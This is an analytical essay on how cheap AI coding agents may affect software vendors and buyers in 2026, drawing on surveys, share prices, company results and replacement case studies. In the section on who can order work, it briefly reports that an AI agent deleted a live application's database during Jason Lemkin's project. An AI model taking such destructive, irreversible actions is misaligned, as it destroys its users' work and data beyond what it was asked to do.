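Developers mostly seem to accept responsibility for the AI-generated code they use. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) studied 1,154 posts from online discussions of low-quality AI output in software development. One widely supported norm was "It's not AI's code, it's my code". *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) says that humans should remain fully accountable for every line that ships.

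When three people ship a million lines of code, it is unclear what it means for them to be accountable for every line. They can promise to repair whatever breaks, as a contractor would, but they can't vouch for code they haven't read. A software firm that accepts responsibility for the result may therefore be worth paying for a customer who can't judge code, even if the code costs almost nothing.

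### Review load and upkeep

The posts that Baltes and colleagues studied include several complaints familiar from offshoring. One developer called AI "strangely similar to offshoring", because it completed the nominal task more cheaply but needed much more oversight to deal with the extra problems. Another said that development took less time but review took more, with no obvious benefit. On one team, six reviewers received 30 sets of changes a day. If each set takes an hour to read and the reviewers split the work evenly, each of them spends five hours a day on review.

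Reviewers also had to deal with AI output they hadn't asked for. The open-source project *curl* stopped offering rewards for finding security flaws after AI-generated reports that revealed none used up its volunteers' time. Offshoring rarely imposed unrequested work on outsiders, because a company had to pay for whatever it ordered. Researchers compare the problem to overgrazing a common pasture, since the person who generates the code saves time but uses up someone else's.

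These posts show what developers complain about, but not how common the problems are, because the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop", which satisfied users have little reason to write. They collected the posts in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The paper also cites a large 2025 comparison in which AI-generated code had more high-risk security flaws than human code, but that comparison also predates the agents that ported Bun.

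Long-term upkeep is the biggest gap in the evidence, because no large system written mostly by agents is old enough for anyone to know what ten years of maintenance costs. That cost matters more than the price of writing the code. Suppose a system costs $1 million to write and $2 million to maintain, like the offshore project in the earlier example. If agents cut the cost of writing by 90% and maintenance costs stay the same, the lifetime cost falls by 30%. If agents also halve maintenance costs, it falls by 63%. But a 45% rise in maintenance costs would cancel the saving on writing.

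Some companies already use agents for maintenance. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes Honk, an agent that makes the same kind of update across thousands of Spotify's code repositories. Reviewing its changes became a bottleneck there too. Bun's developers run a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun day and night and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. By July this had led to around 15 sets of changes.

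### Who can order the work

AI-generated code is available to businesses too small to outsource, which is perhaps its clearest difference from outsourced code. For a shop with ten employees that wanted a small stock-control program, choosing and managing an offshore vendor was too much work. The same shop can now ask an AI agent to write the program.

Getting a program is easier than putting it to use. *The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) describes colleagues who admire a demonstration that someone built in an afternoon, until one asks when it can go live. Siddiqi also recounts how the investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an AI agent, which then deleted the application's database. The remedy was to separate the test version from the live one, which a professional developer would normally have done at the start.

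Baltes and colleagues found a similar story about a designer who built a whole web application with AI. The company hired a freelancer to repair it, and he removed more than 90 of its 100 files. Sumner and Toub got far better results partly because they knew what could go wrong. As of late 2026, anyone can have an agent write code, but the most impressive results still come from people who could have written the code themselves.

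### Two differences that could break the precedent

Offshoring never cut the cost of writing a program enough to make most customers reconsider buying one. A 30% saving on a $500,000 program leaves a bill of $350,000, still far too much for a customer who can buy a similar product for $30,000. A 95% saving would leave $25,000. The two ports came closer to a 95% saving than any offshore project did, though they relied on existing programs and tests.

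The other difference is that agents can also do some of the specifying and checking that reduced offshore customers' savings. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents that analyse requirements, make plans, write code, run tests and use the results to decide what to do next. In the example of the 100-hour program, suppose an agent also does 35 of the 70 hours of other work, and people spend 15 hours checking the agent's work instead of 10. The AI then costs about $1,790 and the people cost $5,000, so the saving rises from 12% to 32%.

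Agents have progressed furthest in testing, where a computer can check whether they succeeded. They can also take over some of the work of running a program, as they have with Bun's bugs. It is least clear how much of the specification work they can take over. Cognition, which would profit from saying otherwise, reports that models still struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints. A contractor in Bangalore found the same things hardest to learn about a bank in Germany, but an agent can ask questions immediately and has no travel costs.

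## What software buyers and sellers have done since coding agents arrived

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic announced a plug-in for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, that helped users review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. Kahn reported that technology shares lost $285 billion in value within 24 hours and that software vendors were among the hardest hit. A legal plug-in can't replace Salesforce's or SAP's systems, so investors were presumably worried about what would come next. *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, published by the business school INSEAD, instead attributes the fall to an article by Citrini Research and puts the losses at nearly $1 trillion over several days. Both the plug-in and the article may have contributed.

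### Cancelled subscriptions and unused seats

Investors thought vendors could lose revenue in two ways. A customer might use a coding agent to write a replacement for a product and cancel its subscription. Or AI might do the work that employees used to do with the product, so fewer of them would need it. That would reduce revenue for the many vendors that charge by the seat (a fee for each employee who uses the software).

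Suppose a company has 200 support staff and pays $100 a month for each of them to use a helpdesk program. If an AI agent answers half of the customers' questions and the company cuts 100 jobs, the vendor's revenue from this customer falls from $20,000 a month to $10,000. The company hasn't written any software, and it may be happy with the program.

The loss of seats has little to do with cheap code and would hurt the vendor even if programs were as expensive to write as they were in 1985. Vendors can respond by charging for work done instead of for users. Salesforce and others now offer prices per conversation or per action that an agent takes, according to *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

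### Share prices from February to December

Software shares fell until April, recovered by October and then fell again.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late January to April | The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% |
| 27 August | Salesforce rose by more than 20% |
| 6 October | The index reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% for the year |
| Late October | ServiceNow fell by 19% after a cautious forecast |
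| 17 November | Salesforce fell by 9.45%, ServiceNow by 6.6% and Workday by 5.8% |
| 2 December | Salesforce fell by more than 10% after hours, while Snowflake rose by as much |

The index figures come from a Reuters report, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Salesforce's stock jumped in August after good results and a wider partnership with Anthropic, whose plug-in had started the panic, according to *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier* (Stenlund, 2026) in the Swedish business paper Realtid.

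Higher profits explain only a small part of the recovery. The software share fund IGV gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, and Ehsan (2026) argued in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that investors were mostly paying more for similar earnings. Jose's figures support this. Between the end of March and early October, the sector's expected earnings growth for 2026 rose from 13.8% to 20.6%, which raises expected earnings by only about 6%. Investors were therefore paying roughly a third more for each dollar of expected profit, and that increase could reverse just as quickly.

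The shares of companies in the index also performed very differently. The security firms CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled in value by October. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) said investors had come to see security software as something companies need before they can adopt AI. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office requests and IT support, was down 42.8% for the year by 20 November, and Salesforce was down about 27% before its December results.

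Even the November fall is hard to interpret. *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, reports two explanations. One is that a series of breakdowns at technology companies made investors think software firms were vulnerable to misuse of AI. The other is that fund managers sold software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither involves customers cancelling subscriptions, so vendors' published results are better evidence of what buyers have done.

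### Vendors' results

Three vendors with very different businesses published results on 2 December.

| | Salesforce | Snowflake | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $11.63 billion | $1.74 billion | $53.2 million |
| Growth over a year | 13% | 43% | −29% |
| Profitability | Operating margin of 22.8%, up from 21.3% | Product gross margin of 72.6%, down from 76% | Adjusted operating loss of $32.7 million |
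| Forecast | 8–10% growth next quarter | 39% growth in product revenue this year | Withdrawn |

Without Informatica, a data management company it bought in November 2025, Salesforce's revenue grew by only about 9%. Informatica contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). The forecast of 8–10% growth next quarter doesn't imply much of a slowdown, because the quarter used for comparison already includes most of Informatica's revenue. Some of next quarter's growth will come from newer acquisitions, though.

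A company losing many customers to in-house software would struggle to grow by 9%, but revenue can grow even when the number of seats falls. If a vendor loses 5% of its seats and raises its price per seat by 10%, its revenue still grows by 4.5%. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive, described the company's seats as "durable". Benioff is not a neutral judge, and regular seat counts would be more convincing.

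Contracts also delay the effect of any decision to leave. If they last three years and renewals fall evenly over that time, only a quarter of customers could have left between February and October. If a fifth of those had cancelled, the vendor would have lost 5% of its revenue, which growth elsewhere could easily cover. Revenue that Salesforce had under contract for the following 12 months grew by 14%, and the company expects that growth to slow to 9%. Part of the slowdown is again due to Informatica. Benioff also said that customers were signing longer contracts, which suggests that many don't plan to leave soon, unless Salesforce gave them discounts for committing.

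Snowflake shows how a vendor can gain from AI. It stores and analyses companies' data, and charges for the computing and storage they use. An agent that searches a customer's sales records uses Snowflake's computers just as an employee's search would, so customers' bills rise as they use more agents. Its net revenue retention was 129%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier spent 29% more in total, even counting those who left or cut back.

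But Snowflake keeps less of each dollar it earns from AI work. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the service, fell from 76% to 72.6%, and Snowflake attributed part of the fall to its AI products. Providing a traditional program to one more user costs almost nothing, but an agent may call an AI model many times to finish a single task, and each call costs money. Snowflake's gross profit on its products still rose by nearly 40%, because revenue growth more than made up for the lower margin.

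C3.ai comes closest to a failure. It sold ready-made AI applications to large companies, and is now folding them into C3 Code, a tool that customers use to build their own. The company evidently thinks customers would rather build applications than buy them. But its revenue was already falling in 2025 after it reorganised its sales staff, so coding agents can't have caused the whole decline.

Salesforce seems to think that software companies are still worth buying. During the quarter it completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin and agreed to buy Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion. All three sell software for customer service or marketing. Paying nearly $12 billion for them would be odd if an agent could soon write their programs for a few thousand dollars, although Salesforce may mainly want the companies' customers and engineers. According to AktienCheck, the rating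 agency S&P cut Salesforce's credit rating from A+ to A in early November because of its acquisitions and payments to shareholders.

Atlassian, which sells project-management software, laid off 10% of its staff in March, and INSEAD Knowledge presents this as part of AI's effect on the industry. The layoffs may equally have been a response to the fall in the company's share price. The vendors most exposed to customers building their own software are probably too small to publish accounts, so their losses would appear only in customers' stories.

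### Klarna, a testimonials page and a hardware maker

The most famous replacement of purchased software happened before coding agents were good enough to do it. In August 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, told investors that Klarna had shut down Salesforce and would soon drop Workday, which sells HR software. In March 2025 he explained that Klarna had moved data from many separate programs into an internal system, built partly on a database from the vendor Neo4j. For HR, Klarna switched to Deel, another software company. Many people had taken the 2024 announcement to mean that AI had replaced both products, but Siemiatkowski said Klarna had not replaced Salesforce with an AI model.

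Klarna therefore replaced Workday with a rival's product, and Salesforce at least partly with the work of an in-house team. Klarna had hundreds of engineers, so few other Salesforce customers could easily have done the same. Fowler (2026), in *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is*, suggests that the story spread because it fitted the mood, regardless of what Klarna had replaced.

A much smaller case is clearer. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code*, the software engineer Gergely Orosz describes how he stopped paying for Shoutout, a service that displayed readers' praise on his website. He needed an invoice, but the billing page had been broken since 2023 and customer support sent him a link that didn't work. He asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to plan a replacement, changed the plan to put the quotes in a separate file, tested the result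 and put it online. Support sent a working link two hours later, after he had already replaced Shoutout.

At $100 an hour, Orosz's 20 minutes cost about $33, which he would recover in just over three months. An employee who couldn't program might need a full day, which at $50 an hour would take more than three years to recover. Orosz also had to correct the agent when it used the wrong page layout. He says he rebuilt only the features he used, and that Shoutout has at least ten times as many. He also says he did it partly because he thought it would be an interesting challenge, which is unlikely to be a reason for many companies to replace software such as their accounting system.

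Forrester, which sells advice to IT managers, describes a far more ambitious attempt in *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* At an event in Hong Kong, one of its analysts met the managing director of a 70-person consumer electronics company who was replacing its systems for planning, HR, sales and customer support, and planned to replace its online shop too. For the HR system, Claude interviewed the HR manager for two hours about attendance, leave and hiring, then turned her answers into requirements and a list of tasks. Codex wrote the code, and the company had a working system 48 hours later.

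The managing director said he was saving tens of thousands of dollars a month on licences and transaction fees. That seems like a lot for 70 employees, since even $20,000 would be $286 each. The saving may also depend on how AI companies charge. His system used 250 million tokens a day on four subscriptions. If he had to pay $1 per million tokens instead, the bill would be $7,500 a month, and at $3 it would be $22,500.

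He valued speed more than the savings, because his competitors can copy a new product within weeks and his staff worked faster with programs that matched how they did things. But he never reads the code, so if it miscalculates someone's leave, or if he quits, his employees may have trouble finding out how the system works. The account also comes only from him and covers an early stage.

A larger company would probably need to hire people for this. TechTalks' *Why AI won't kill SaaS* imagines a company with 300 employees that pays $150 per employee per month for its software, or $540,000 a year. Two experienced engineers would cost $320,000, and hosting and AI another $60,000, so building the software itself would save the company $160,000. At those prices, a company would need at least 212 employees to save money. A third engineer at the same salary would use up the entire saving. The two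 engineers would also have to replace four kinds of product and keep them running, and the company would depend heavily on both.

TechTalks also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still pay for Slack, Salesforce's messaging product, although they have the best coding agents. They could surely build something similar, but their engineers' time is worth more on other work. The same is true of many companies that could save a few thousand dollars by replacing a product.

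### Surveys of executives

These cases don't show how common replacement is. The best survey is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those whose organisations regularly used AI, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

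| Industry | Skipped at least one purchase |
|---|---|
| Technology | 41% |
| Healthcare | 39% |
| Professional services | 38% |
| Energy and materials | 38% |
| Financial institutions | 36% |
| Consumer goods and retail | 29% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 27% |
| Insurance | 19% |
| Public and social sector | 17% |

It is easy to read too much into the 32%. A company that uses 100 products and skips buying one extra feature counts the same as one that replaces its whole accounting system. The question was also about purchases that companies decided not to make, so vendors could have kept all their existing revenue and lost some future growth instead, which is harder to see in their results.

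Technology companies' lead makes sense because they have engineers who can check the code. The high figure for healthcare is more surprising because the industry is heavily regulated, but only 47 people in healthcare answered, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 25% to 53%. Nearly half of the companies that earned the most from AI had skipped a purchase and built the software themselves, compared with 31% of the others, according to Webindia123's *AI coding agents threaten to reshape software spending* (2026).

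The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) got much higher numbers when it surveyed 534 senior American executives in April and May. Of those whose organisations were investing in AI, 87% said they were testing or using in-house software built with AI, and 76% said that off-the-shelf software no longer met their specific needs. An organisation can easily build software and still buy it, for instance by writing a small program that copies data out of Salesforce every morning. EY's respondents also seem to have answered generously, since 98% reported a positive return on AI, while only 37% in McKinsey's survey said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit.

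EY's less flattering results may be more reliable. Problems with in-house AI-built software were slowing progress at 72% of these organisations. Executives mentioned programs the IT department didn't know about (34%), compliance (33%) and security (32%). But EY and McKinsey both sell advice on AI, so they benefit if executives believe that building software is important and difficult to do without help.

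### Gartner's $234 billion

Gartner (2026), which sells research to both software buyers and vendors, made the most widely quoted forecast. In July it estimated that AI agents would put up to $234 billion of enterprise application spending at risk by 2030, about 20% of that year's spending on enterprise applications sold as SaaS.

The estimate concerns a danger Gartner calls "agentic arbitrage", not customers writing their own software. In agentic arbitrage, an agent completes a task across several systems, so employees have less reason to open each one. For example, an employee preparing for a sales meeting might now look up the customer in one program, unpaid bills in another and recent complaints in a third. An agent can collect and summarize all of this. The company still needs the three systems to hold the data, but it may not want to pay for as many people to use them.

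Gartner analyst George Brocklehurst called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Channel Dive reported that Gartner also expects overall software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030, which presumably means 12% a year. If spending on enterprise applications grew that fast for four years and vendors then lost the entire 20%, they would still take in about 26% more than at the start. That is growth of about 6% a year, which would disappoint investors but be far from a collapse.

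Brian Mulberry, a strategist at the investment firm Zacks, told Jose that more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat in the second half of 2027. This is plausible for companies like the one in Hong Kong, whose costs depend on the price of tokens. For most others, paying for AI is a small part of what it takes to replace a system.

### Products that customers replace and products they keep

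The replacements so far have a few things in common.

| | Easier to replace | Harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | High for the few features a customer uses | Low compared with the time needed to build and maintain a substitute |
| **Complexity** | Forms, approvals and displays for one team | Processes that connect many departments |
| **Legal duties** | None, or one country's rules | Payslips, taxes and audits in many countries |
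| **Data** | The customer's own, and easy to export | Data the vendor collects, or that other companies share through it |
| **Examples** | Shoutout, a simple helpdesk | Workday, LexisNexis, payment networks |

A low price gives a seller little protection if the product does very little. Shoutout cost only $10 a month, but it did nothing more for Orosz once it had displayed the quotes. Customers have a reason to keep paying for a product that sends alerts, tracks changes in the law or produces new data. Forrester similarly considers a subscription hard to justify if someone who understands the problem can reproduce 80% of the product's value in a weekend.

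Legal duties matter more for customers that operate in many countries. Forrester, for example, attributes Workday's value to HR rules that satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions. The Hong Kong company could replace its HR system partly because it had only 70 employees and perhaps only a few sets of rules to follow. A multinational with the same coding agent would have to find out the holiday pay rules in every country where it operates and watch for changes.

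INSEAD Knowledge argues that big companies also buy software partly to transfer risk, because a company that writes its own has no vendor to blame or sue if the software leaks customers' data. But contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay, and regulators may still hold the buyer responsible. A vendor can still spread the cost of security audits over thousands of buyers.

Data that the customer doesn't own is perhaps a software seller's strongest protection. An agent could write a search page for legal cases in an afternoon, but it couldn't supply LexisNexis's collection. Sales software has less of this protection because the customer's own staff typed in most of the data, though moving years of records is still unpleasant.

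### Ekerdt, Hart and Cortada

Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook University, told Kahn that he expects more niche software but thinks existing software firms will make it. Companies have become more specialised for most of the past century, and software firms already have people and procedures for reviewing, securing and maintaining code. Other companies would have to develop these themselves. EY's finding that 72% of organisations had problems with their own AI-built software supports his view, but the Hong Kong company and the purchases skipped by companies in McKinsey's survey are evidence that some customers will try to build their own anyway.

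Ekerdt's prediction could come true and still be bad for vendors. Kahn compares software with printing, where desktop publishing in the 1980s let companies design documents themselves. The number of American commercial print shops rose to 62,000 in 1995, and printing employment peaked at about 680,000 in 1998. But typesetters and paste-up artists lost their work, and competition among print shops reduced profits until many merged. Print shops also had presses that most customers couldn't afford, whereas a software vendor's customers can rent the same computers and AI models as the vendor.

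Hart expects some customers to threaten to build their own software when they bargain with vendors. The threat can lower prices even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for a product, and building and maintaining its own version would cost $300,000 a year. The vendor has no reason to give a discount. If agents cut that cost to $70,000 a year, and the customer would pay another $15,000 to avoid the trouble, the vendor can't safely charge more than $85,000, which is 15% less than before.

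If many customers were bargaining like this, we would expect vendors' margins to fall. Salesforce's operating margin rose over the year, so any discounts were small enough for savings elsewhere to cover them. Clients of the Indian services firms got lower prices on many contracts, but they could switch to another services firm, probably more easily than a customer could leave Salesforce.

Cortada expects vendors to add AI to their products and customers to use AI through those products. Many vendors have added it so far. On the day it reported its results, Salesforce introduced a plug-in that connects its software to ChatGPT. It already had similar plug-ins for Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. Employees can update their sales records through ChatGPT, while Salesforce still holds the data and controls who may see it.

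He also points out that companies change important systems slowly. They took four decades to move from COBOL to newer languages, and most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. Coding agents should shorten such moves, as they did with the port of Bun. But companies were slow partly because they feared breaking something, and a payroll system will still need months of parallel testing. If Cortada is right, we would expect vendors to do well in the first year, as they have in 2026, whether or not customers leave later.

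### The case that vendors will lose this time

Fowler, a software engineer and author, makes the best argument that cheap code will hurt product firms in a way it didn't before. He thinks customers put up with standard programs that didn't quite fit, as many did with SAP's R/3, only because writing a new program was so expensive.

If agents make the first copy of a program cheap to produce, customers no longer have to accept software that fits them poorly. Fowler imagines an approval process that 50 people use and that is unique to one company because of two acquisitions, three jurisdictions and an old legal settlement. Today the company would spend months adapting a general product. With logins, hosting and data already in place, a small team using agents could take a few days to write exactly what those 50 people need. An insurer might produce 20 such programs a year and cancel three subscriptions.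 There would then be more software, but vendors would earn less from it.

Fowler doesn't expect vendors to disappear, because he thinks companies will keep paying others to store important data, follow changes in the law, connect to outside networks and provide support when something breaks. But a vendor that supplies only these services, while customers write their own programs on top, may not be able to charge as much as it does now for the whole product. It could also lose seats as agents take over employees' work, and it would have to compete with AI companies that also supply it.

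The weakest assumption in this argument is that companies can describe what they need. Forrester's analyst thought the Hong Kong managing director was unusual because he could see his company as a set of processes to redesign, and thought few organisations understand how they work so clearly. A large bank can use the same agents, but it would also have to decide who owns each program and who is accountable when it fails.

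Price rises can also outweigh the savings from cancelling subscriptions. If Fowler's insurer has 100 equally priced subscriptions, cancelling three saves it 3%. If the other 97 vendors raise their prices by 5%, it will pay almost 2% more in total than before.
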